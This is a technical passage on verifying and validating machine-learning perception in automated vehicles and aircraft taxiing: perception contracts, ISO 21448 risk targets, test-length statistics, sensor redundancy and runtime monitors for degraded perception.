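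Astorga and colleagues tested the program on a small electric vehicle that follows a lane at 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h, and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. All the images came from a simulator. The vehicle's invariant at first required each step to bring the vehicle closer to the centre of the lane and into better alignment. This was too strict, because near the centre even a tiny error steers the vehicle slightly the wrong way, so they allowed small deviations there.

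They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and collected 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values. In 30 regions, every estimate in the training data preserved the relaxed invariant. The program found contracts for all 30 when the formulas used only the errors, and for 26 when they used the true and estimated values separately. When the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, it found contracts for 28 regions with the first kind of formula and 30 with the second.

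In the other ten regions, the model's errors could break the invariant. For example, when the vehicle was at the edge of the road and faced away from the centre, perception often failed and the controller steered off the road. A contract for such a region can describe the acceptable estimates, but the model does not always meet it. The method shows developers where the model has to improve.

Astorga and colleagues then simulated 800 new drives of 20 seconds each. In the 30 safe regions, the contracts correctly classified 99.9% of the estimates as acceptable or unacceptable. In the other ten, they classified 80% or 89% correctly, depending on the type of formula, so the contracts are least accurate where the model is weakest. Some of the proofs are also incomplete, because the researchers accepted a contract as safe when the solver returned only false counterexamples.

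One example shows the value of checking estimates against a contract instead of waiting for the vehicle to leave its lane. On a three-lane road, the model detected only two lanes, and the vehicle did not steer back as it should have. This did no harm at low speed, so a tester who watched only that drive would have passed the model, but at a higher speed the same error would have broken the invariant.

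### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely the aircraft is to stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities measured on 11,108 images, rather than stating a maximum error as a contract does.

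| True heading | Estimated as left | Estimated as straight | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network also misjudged the aircraft's position near the edge, placing it on the centreline in 38% of the images where it was far to the left. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the better results on the centreline to training images that mainly showed aircraft following it. The model in the lane-keeping study had the same weakness, and both models are least reliable where errors are most dangerous.

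Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of states, to calculate the probability of each failure within a given number of steps. They also added a guard that checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. The system takes another picture after each rejection and stops after ten rejections in a row. Adding the guard lowered the calculated probability of both failures.

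The calculation assumes that each error depends only on the aircraft's current state, which makes the chance of ten rejections in a row 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But successive images of the same piece of taxiway look much alike, so one rejection probably makes the next more likely. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a persistent error of this kind, in which TaxiNet's network mistook a runway marking for the centreline and the aircraft left the runway. One such marking hardly changes the probabilities in a table averaged over thousands of images.

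The choice of limit also matters. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The network that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed had an average position error of 1.2 metres. An aircraft could stay within their 8-metre limit and still fail Boeing's requirement.

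*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the rest of the system, rather than the network's measured errors, to calculate the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. This assumption is the most permissive requirement the developers could set for the network. They can use it to train and test the network, and to check its outputs during operation.

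### What the proof covers

A proof can cover the control loop because engineers can describe the loop completely. They have the controller's code and equations for the vehicle's motion. A few variables, such as distance, heading and speed, describe the vehicle's state, so a solver can show that the invariant holds for all their values. The proof depends on the accuracy of the equations, which may leave out something like a skid.

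Whether the perception model meets its contract depends on the images it receives, and nobody can define the set of possible images. Astorga and colleagues therefore say that developers cannot prove that the model meets its contract and have to test it instead. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a forerunner of the work on contracts, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) expected full formal verification of perception models to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. It remains difficult, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still checks conformance to the contract against data.

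In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to set statistical limits on perception errors. The method starts with a set of measured errors, sorted from smallest to largest. If a new error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to fall at any place in the order. With 99 measured errors, a new one has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th. Perception errors are larger near a corner, so Geng and colleagues calculate separate limits for different parts of the track. They then use these limits in a proof about the car's motion.

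One study used a simulated racing car, one tenth of full size, that takes a corner using lidar. It showed with 95% confidence that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, which took 212 hours of computation for five seconds of driving. A limit that may fail in one run in 20 would be far too weak for the pedestrian brake. To reach one in 1,000, the developers would need at least 999 recorded approaches, and with exactly that number the limit would be the largest error among them. If the model missed the pedestrian completely in one of these approaches, there would be no finite limit. Contracts therefore work better for models that make small errors in estimating a quantity than for models that occasionally miss an object altogether.

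Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on contracts offers no guarantee once conditions differ from those in the data. They add a test that uses data from the new surroundings to calculate the probability that the model's errors still fall within the verified range. In a simple simulation, a vehicle reached its goal in every run under the original conditions. When they shifted its position estimates, its success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the test score fell to zero in all ten cases.

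The test is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. Even under unchanged conditions, the score was only between 0.65 and 0.78. The score is a median over the system's states, so it can be high even when the errors in nearly half the states are outside the verified range. Peper and colleagues left smaller shifts out of the comparison because they could not clearly classify them, but developers are most likely to overlook those shifts.

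Contracts can also help to set the ODD. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find the range of conditions, such as lighting, in which a vision-based landing system remains stable. Developers using this method restrict the ODD according to the errors the controller can tolerate.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Every contract compares an estimate with a true value, so somebody must be able to measure the true value. The distance to an obstacle is straightforward to measure, but what a traffic officer wants is much harder. An officer beside an empty lane may be waving the car on or ordering it to stop, and the position, size and speed of everything in the scene can be almost the same in both cases. A car that stopped for every person at the roadside would obey an order to stop, but it would also often brake unnecessarily.

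Restricting the ODD, for instance to motorways, removes some of these hazards, but an officer can still direct traffic on a motorway after an accident. The table sorts hazards by whether developers can bound them without the car having to interpret what it detects.

| Hazard | Does a bound depend on meaning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A solid obstacle in the car's path | No | Its position and size are enough to require braking |
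| A stationary obstacle beyond a bend | No | The car can match its speed to the distance it can see |
| Hard braking for nothing | No | A cap on force and duration holds for every output |
| Leaving the lane or taxiway | Partly | Position and heading can be measured, but the system has to follow the right line |
| An unfamiliar road sign | Yes | The sign is not an obstacle, and only its meaning requires a response |
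| A traffic officer's gesture | Yes | The same geometry can require the car to stop or to go |
| A school bus's extended stop arm | Yes | The car may have to stop although its lane is clear |
| A child about to run into the road | Yes | The path is still clear, and without a prediction the car would have to crawl past every child |

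## Bounding the remaining risk by testing

Even with these design measures, the example car will sometimes brake for nothing or report a pedestrian too late. The developers have to show that this happens rarely enough. They start with an acceptance criterion, which states how much harm is tolerable. They then derive a validation target from it, which is a test result they will accept as evidence that the car meets the criterion. ISO's examples are one accident per X km for the criterion and an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour for the target.

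### From tolerable harm to a tolerable rate

No test can show how much harm is tolerable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* lists the rationales that ISO 21448 gives for setting a limit. Developers can require the car to prevent more harm than it causes, or to be at least as safe as a comparable system already in use. They can also limit the added risk to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate, or reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest a separate limit on the crash rate for each severity class.

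In ISO's example for an emergency braking system, needless braking may occur no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers find the average distance between these collisions by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The limit is strict because most needless braking causes no collision, but it is also lenient because it is based on the unrealistic assumption that the system prevents every rear-end collision.

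Suppose the developers accept one severe injury from needless braking every 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. ISO 21448 converts this into a tolerable rate of needless braking:

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P_{E|HB}\cdot P_{C|E}\cdot P_{S|C}}$$

A_H is the tolerable rate of harm and R_HB the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that another vehicle is following closely when the car brakes (exposure), that its driver then cannot avoid a collision (loss of control), and that the collision severely injures someone (severity). With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the tolerable rate of unnecessary braking is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once every 250,000 hours.

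In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) raise three objections to this formula. It leaves out some of the conditions on which each probability depends, it covers only one hazardous behaviour, and it treats the probabilities as known from field data although they can depend on the system itself. For example, the probability of a severe injury might be 0.5 in general accident statistics but 0.8 when a car brakes at full force for no reason. The tolerable rate then falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the car can also injure the people behind it by braking too hard for a real pedestrian, the 10⁻⁷ has to cover both behaviours.

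Putze and colleagues replace the formula with a sum over every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T)$$

The sum resolves all three objections, provided the developers justify each probability for their own car. But it includes only combinations somebody has identified, so it leaves out harm from unknown triggering conditions. A road test also covers those, because it counts needless braking whatever the cause.

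### How long a test must last

If needless braking occurs independently and at a constant rate R, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−RT). The developers make the test long enough that a car exactly at the limit would be unlikely to get through it. For a confidence c, this requires

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{R}$$

At 95% confidence and 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the test takes about 750,000 hours, or two and a half years for a hundred cars that each drive eight hours a day. Testing the rate of severe injuries directly would take 30 million hours, or about a century with the same cars. The test is shorter only because of the three probabilities, so an error in them can make it too short.

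*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* says that ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level and that the standard's own example has a confidence of 67%. Using 67% would cut the test to 277,000 hours, while 99% would lengthen it to 1.15 million hours.

A pass at 95% confidence means that a car that brakes for nothing exactly as often as allowed would have failed the test 19 times out of 20. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe enough. Cars that are safe enough often fail too. A car that brakes for nothing half as often as allowed has only a 22% chance of completing 750,000 hours without doing so, and one that does so a tenth as often as allowed has a 74% chance.

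The developers can allow one event only if they plan a test of 1.19 million hours from the start. If they plan for 750,000 hours and extend the test to 1.19 million after seeing one event, a car at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests let developers check results as they arrive without raising this chance, but they rarely shorten the test in the best case. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* calculates that, at 99% confidence, a sequential test can be shorter than the ordinary one in the best case only if a car of the standard it is meant to pass would fail more than 92% of the time.

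The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Putze and colleagues give civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take 3 billion hours to test directly.

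### Testing a more frequent event

Late reports of pedestrians need a different test, because they can only occur when the car meets a pedestrian. In the earlier illustration, somebody stepped in front of the car and the driver failed to react once every 100,000 km, and the model was allowed to report at most one in 1,000 of these people too late. About 3,000 such encounters without a late report would show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit. Collecting them on the road would take about 300 million km of driving, but developers can stage them with dummies on a test track.

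The developers then have two estimates, one of how often encounters happen and one of how often the model fails in them. The errors add up, so they need 97.5% confidence in each to have at least 95% in the product. This raises the number of staged encounters to about 3,700. (They have to count encounters, because frames from one approach are not independent.)

Needless braking can be split in a similar way. The brake controller ignores many false predictions of a collision, for instance because they vanish after one frame. If at most one in 100 leads to braking, the tolerable rate of false predictions is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and 7,500 hours of testing without a false prediction are enough. The developers still have to establish the one-in-100 figure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a proposal to estimate it by running recordings from older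 cars through the current software. This works only if the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new car. A new model whose errors last longer would trigger the brakes more often, and the paper identifies no established way to correct for such differences.

### Redundant sensors and common causes

Suppose either the camera or a radar can trigger the brakes, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. The developers could then test each sensor in about 3,000 encounters instead of testing the pair directly in 3 million.

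If 5% of the misses have a common cause, such as heavy spray, the probability that both sensors miss somebody is

$$0.05\times 0.001 + (0.95\times 0.001)^2 \approx 5.1\times10^{-5}$$

or about one in 20,000. Nearly all of this comes from the first term. Halving the independent misses of both sensors would hardly change the result, so the developers should work on the spray.

Proving that the sensors fail independently can take as much testing as redundancy saves. If the camera misses once in 1,000 encounters, keeping shared misses down to one in a million means showing that the radar fails in no more than one in 1,000 of the cases in which the camera fails. The developers need about 3,000 camera misses to show this, which take 3 million encounters to collect. They can shorten the work by provoking camera misses on a test track, for example with a low sun, and checking whether the radar still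 detects the dummy, but this covers only the causes they already know.

### The Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of how a carmaker combines these methods. It describes the approach behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request.

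Werling and colleagues argue that the standards don't adequately explain how to derive performance requirements for components from the criterion for the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 suggests doing this but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done it. This gap matters less when a driver is watching, because limits on steering and braking prevent the failures that the driver could not handle, and developers can test the remaining ones on the complete car. A Level 3 system gets little help from the driver, so its components need their own numerical targets. The criticism is consistent with what Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues had found in published safety arguments. It applies to the standards rather than to the research, which already offered derivations for particular scenarios.

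The framework starts with a rate of injury for human drivers. In the paper's example, 10⁹ hours of manual driving in traffic jams produce 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries, so the rate of severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car's rate must be lower than this by a safety factor. The developers then list hazard scenarios and give each a share of the total allowed rate. Trees falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause a severe injury about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour even if the car never reacted, so the developers accept this risk as it is. A vehicle stopped partly in the car's lane is a much greater risk.

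| Partly blocked lane | Value |
|---|---|
| How often it occurs | Once every 50 hours |
| Probability of a collision if the car does not react | 1 |
| Probability that the collision is fatal | 0.1 |
| Fatal collisions if the car never reacts | 2 × 10⁻³ per hour |
| Share of the tolerable risk | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Permitted probability that the car fails to react | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A direct test of the last figure would take about 2 million trials. The design therefore uses a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them request it. One sensor's error then neither prevents braking nor causes it. In a test with 1,000 trials, the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. For n_f misses in n trials, the framework estimates the probability of a miss as

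$$\hat p = \frac{n_f+1}{n+2}$$

This is the average of the values still plausible after the test, if every value was equally plausible before it. The sensors get 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (At one point the paper prints these values ten times too small.) If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 trials without a failure to give the same estimate, so the design cuts the testing by a factor of 100. The estimate is still 22 times the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷, and it is an average rather than an upper limit. If each sensor's miss rate were at its own 95% upper limit, the combined probability would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

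Werling and colleagues therefore go beyond this calculation. Because a late detection can still reduce the impact speed, they treat the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle as a random quantity and look for the factors that influence it. Their example considers the obstacle's position and angle, the car's speed and rain. Changing one factor at a time in 100 trials shows an effect of position and speed only. Testing all 16 combinations in 96 trials also shows an effect of angle. In the formula used to simulate the data, the angle has no effect at low speed and a large one at high speed. The one-at-a-time trials missed this effect because they varied the angle only at low speed.

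A Bayesian network combines the factors with data from customers' cars on how often each factor occurs and how the factors vary together. A program draws random cases from the network, calculates the impact speed in each and estimates the injuries. In the example, 100,000 cases give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per blocked lane, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The hourly figure for this one scenario is seven times the limit for all driving.

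The simulation also shows that the risk comes from higher speeds, at which the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs longer to stop. The team rejects a lower speed limit for the whole function because customers could then use the function less often. It also keeps the delay that filters out false detections. The customer data show that such obstacles appear when the neighbouring lane is congested, so the team instead limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. A test of the complete car would have shown that the risk was too high but given much less help in finding this remedy.

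The framework assumes that different sensor types and separate training data make the remaining failures independent, and that the network contains the important common causes. Werling and colleagues note that both radar and lidar can have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background, which is one such cause. If another sensor shared 5% of the second sensor's misses, the probability of failure would rise by 10⁻⁴, nine times the original estimate. The calculation leaves out software faults because the framework relies on the development rules of ISO 26262 to make them rare enough. The simulation's stated margin of error, about 19%, covers only random sampling and not mistakes in the network. Werling and colleagues also say that they sacrificed some realism in the numbers, so the example explains the method but isn't evidence of how safe BMW's car is.

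### Using what developers already know

The zero-event bound does not use what the developers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by combining the test results with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses earlier beliefs about the failure rate. The required test time can depend heavily on the prior. With a flat prior, which treats all rates alike, the brake needs the same 750,000 hours as before. With Jeffreys' prior, which many statisticians also regard as neutral, it needs 480,000. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* recommends the flat prior until there is an accepted way to quantify earlier knowledge.

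Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for people who can defend one belief about the failure rate but not a whole distribution. The developers might be 90% confident, from the design and earlier products, that the car brakes for nothing at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, ten times better than required. Many priors fit this belief. The method uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test, which here puts 90% of the probability at exactly 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 10% just above the limit. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the better rate and R the limit, then after T hours without an event

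$$P(\text{rate} \le R) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-RT}}$$

Developers who start with 90% confidence reach 95% after about 208,000 hours. Those who start at 80% need 433,000 hours, and those who start at 50% need 818,000, which is more than the ordinary bound requires.

The method guarantees that anyone who holds the stated belief should be at least this confident after the test, whatever else they believe, but it does not check whether the stated belief is justified. For a brake controller, 90% confidence might be based on a long record of similar products. A newly trained perception model has no such record, and the developers' confidence in it may come largely from the same tests they are about to count as evidence.

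A single needless braking during the test reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the worst prior then puts the 90% on a rate of zero, which the event has ruled out. To avoid this, the developers also have to justify a lower limit on the rate.

### Conformal prediction for detectors

Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used for the simulated racing car, needs no belief about the failure rate. It requires only that the new case and the measured ones (the calibration set) be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied it to detecting railway signals in images taken from the train driver's point of view (*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, 2023). The method measures how far the predicted boxes fall short of the true ones on the calibration images, and enlarges every new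 box by a margin calculated from these errors. An enlarged box then contains the whole signal with at least the chosen probability, for example 95%.

A missed signal has no box to enlarge, but conformal risk control, the other method in the title, can limit misses too. It adjusts a setting of the detector until the average loss is small enough, and the developers may define the loss as a missed object. For the pedestrian brake, they could lower the score above which the model reports a person. If the model then misses m people in n calibration encounters, the expected miss rate in a new encounter is at most α provided that

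$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

To meet a limit of one miss in 1,000, the system must not miss anyone in 999 encounters, or must miss at most nine people in 9,999. A lower threshold also produces more false detections, so developers have to recheck the rate of needless braking. If the model gives a person no score, changing the threshold won't make the system detect them.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With 9,999 encounters and nine permitted misses, the true miss rate can exceed one in 1,000 in almost half of these sets, and in one in 20 it exceeds 1.57 in 1,000. The guarantee is also an average over all pedestrians. A model could report 5% of backlit people in dark clothes too late, as in the earlier illustration, and stay within the limit of 0.1% if it rarely failed elsewhere. A separate calibration for this group would reveal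 the problem, but the developers would run one only if they already suspected it.

### Rare conditions

Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the usual cycle of testing and fixing may stop working long before a car is safe enough. This could happen if failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many conditions are each extremely rare but together cause a large share of the failures.

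Consider two cars that both fail once every 100,000 hours. The first has ten triggering conditions, each of which causes a failure once in a million hours. The second has 10,000 conditions, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. In a million hours of testing, each car fails about ten times. If the developers repair every cause they find, they remove about 63% of the first car's risk but only 0.1% of the second's. Removing 63% of the second car's risk would take a billion hours of testing. Developers could detect this problem by estimating how many conditions remain undiscovered, since almost every failure of the second car has a new cause.

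The argument is strong against relying on repairs for safety, but the zero-event bound still holds. Ten thousand rare conditions cause events in a test as often as ten common ones with the same total rate, so 750,000 hours without an event is equally good evidence for both cars. The developers can measure the second car's risk but cannot reduce it much by repairing one cause at a time. Capping braking force or lowering speed is more useful because it limits the harm from all 10,000 conditions at once.

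### Differences between the test and the road

Every bound so far assumes that the test resembles later use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that nobody can fully describe how often each input will occur on the road. A measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate in use.

Developers can correct for differences they know about. In the earlier illustration, the model reported 1.6% of people too late in low sun and 0.065% otherwise, and the sun was low in 5% of encounters. Of 3,000 ordinary encounters, only 150 would be in low sun, with two or three late reports. If the developers stage half of the 3,000 encounters in low sun, they can expect 24 late reports there and measure the low-sun rate much more precisely. To estimate the overall rate on the road, they count each low-sun encounter as 0.1 of an encounter and each of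 the rest as 1.9. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no study that had used it to shorten road tests, partly because a route has too many properties to describe.

The developers can set a cautious limit on the failure rate even without exact weights. If no situation is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most three times the rate under test conditions. The developers could allow for this by testing three times as long. But no factor is large enough to cover a situation that the test left out, such as snow in a programme of summer drives, so they have to exclude snow from the ODD or test in it. ISO 21448 also requires them to keep watching for such problems once customers are using the car.

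### Software updates

A hundred test cars take two and a half years to drive 750,000 hours, and a carmaker may want to change the perception model several times in that time. Strictly, each change restarts the count of test hours, because even a small change can alter the model's behaviour in situations where it used to work.

The best way to keep some of the evidence is to record the raw sensor data and run them through each new version. Werling and colleagues do this with their test-track experiments to avoid repeating them for every software version. The method works well for needless braking, because the recorded drive stays valid until the new software would have braked. It is less informative about what happens afterwards, when the car would have moved differently from the one in the recording. The recordings also need to come from the same sensors. They lose their value as an independent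 test if developers use them to improve the model, so Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to them.

Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have also studied how far evidence about an old system supports confidence in a supposedly better replacement. In a simple version of the argument, if the developers are 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets it too. The 90% figure is hard to justify for a retrained model.

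Customers' cars accumulate driving hours much faster than test cars. At an hour a day each, 100,000 of them cover 750,000 hours in about eight days. The carmaker could run the new model in these cars without connecting it to the brakes, and record each time it would have braked. This provides evidence about needless braking before anybody depends on the new version. It provides much less evidence about late reports, because encounters in which the driver fails to react are rare and somebody has to find the people the model missed.

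## Detecting at run time that perception has degraded

If the developers of the pedestrian brake never tested it in snow, they cannot say how the model behaves in those conditions, but the car may be able to detect snow. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the car can rely on the perception output. Developers can then work with an incomplete specification, because they only have to show that the model works in some range of conditions and that the monitor detects when the car leaves that range. The car can then slow down, warn the driver or rely more on another sensor.

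The monitor has to prevent a miss that happens without an alert. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{miss, no alert}) = P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{no alert} \mid \text{miss})$$

In the earlier illustration, the model reported 0.14% of people too late. If the monitor gives an alert in nine out of ten of those encounters, 0.014% of people are reported too late with no alert. The nine out of ten is a share of the model's misses, so a monitor that recognises 90% of foggy roads may not achieve it. The model may miss most people on the other 10%, or in clear weather.

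### Blocked sensors and poor visibility

The simplest monitors check whether the sensor still receives a usable signal. Dirt on the lens blurs the picture, so software can measure how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. It can also count the pixels at maximum brightness, since there are more of them when the sun shines into the lens, and look for patches of the image that stay the same while the car moves.

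Fog reduces contrast with distance. In Koschmieder's model, an object with contrast C₀ close up has the following contrast at distance d:

$$C = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

Fog density determines β. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, or about 3/β. At a visibility of 100 metres, a person 23 metres away keeps half their contrast. That may be more than enough for the model to detect someone in a yellow coat but too little for someone in grey, so an accurate measurement of the fog is not enough to predict whether the model will miss anybody.

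Developers also have little real fog data for testing. The *Foggy Driving* dataset, which *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives as an example, has 101 real images. Even if a monitor detected the fog in all of them, its miss rate on such images could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

Visibility checks cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. For the rest, developers use out-of-distribution scores, which measure how much an input differs from the training data. The simplest score uses the probabilities P that a classifier assigns to the possible classes j of an image x:

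$$A(x) = 1 - \max_j P(j \mid x)$$

A run-time monitor can score each image as one minus the classifier's highest class probability and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. The score is 0.06 if the classifier assigns 94% to "pedestrian", and 0.60 if its highest probability is only 40%. Other scores compare the network's internal values for the new image with those for the training images.

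In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested the simple score and two refinements on four image classifiers. They set each threshold to catch 95% of the pictures from an unfamiliar collection. With the most realistic unfamiliar collection, the monitors also rejected 46% to 72% of the familiar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures were random noise, one of the refined scores had a false alarm rate of 0.5% with one network and 99.8% with another, which was more confident about noise than about real pictures. Developers therefore have to test the monitor again whenever they retrain the model.

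An image can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that light fog was difficult to detect but hardly affected the perception models. Detection improved as the fog impaired the models more, which is desirable for safety. A model can also miss people in images that look entirely ordinary, which is the more worrying error.

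### Predicting the model's misses

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how well monitors distinguish photographs in which a detector missed somebody from those in which it found everyone. It used AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. On everyday photographs, three out-of-distribution scores reached only 52.5% to 54.3%.

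Their own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's failures, reached 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network. They set it to wrongly reject about 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all photographs. A simpler monitor trained with the same labels, but without the detector's internal values, reached 69.1%, so the labels alone do not explain the gain.

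The improvement was much smaller in bad weather, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed 29% of the people in pictures that the monitor had accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar kinds of picture too, but the results in the paper average 34.2% over six kinds. The weather images matter for driving, although some of the six kinds, such as cartoons and tattoos, hardly do.

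In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to predict when a lidar detector would miss road users, using real driving data. Their monitor calculates simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, from the detector's internal values and tracks them over four frames. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector failed in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%. The last column below is derived from that share.

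| Failures the monitor catches | False alarms in frames without a miss | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

An alert at the 95% setting raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. At 99%, every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tested had a false alarm rate above 90%. Following several frames raised the AUROC to 70.4%, from 68.6% for a matched version that used single frames. The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than guessing, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and therefore more confident detections. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor as one signal among several, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

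### Disagreement between sensors

A monitor can also compare two sources. If the radar reports an obstacle at 30 metres and the camera model reports a clear road, at least one is wrong. In the earlier illustration, 5% of the misses by a camera and a radar had a common cause, so comparing the two would reveal about 95% of the camera's misses. In heavy spray, however, both may wrongly report a clear road, and the monitor would detect no fault.

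False radar detections also cause disagreement. If the radar reports a manhole cover as an obstacle several times an hour, most alerts will be due to the radar, and the monitor cannot distinguish these from the camera's misses. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the comparison to different perception models and adds a second monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Both monitors worked in its first evaluation, but the evaluation was qualitative and tested each one separately, so it gives no error rates for a safety argument.

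### Rules about the output over time

Continuity checks, such as the one on a pedestrian who jumps from 23 to 15 metres, can also run in the car. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when something must be true. One rule reads

$$G\big((\text{dist}<30 \wedge \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf}>0.8)\big)$$

A rule can require the model's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres. In temporal logic, this rule is written using G, which means "always", and F with a time interval, which here means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". A program can automatically turn such a rule into monitoring software.

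In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a similar rule in a driving simulator. For any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres, the model had to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The model failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, the car turned into a low sun and the model stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the failure because the pedestrian had disappeared from the model's output without leaving the area.

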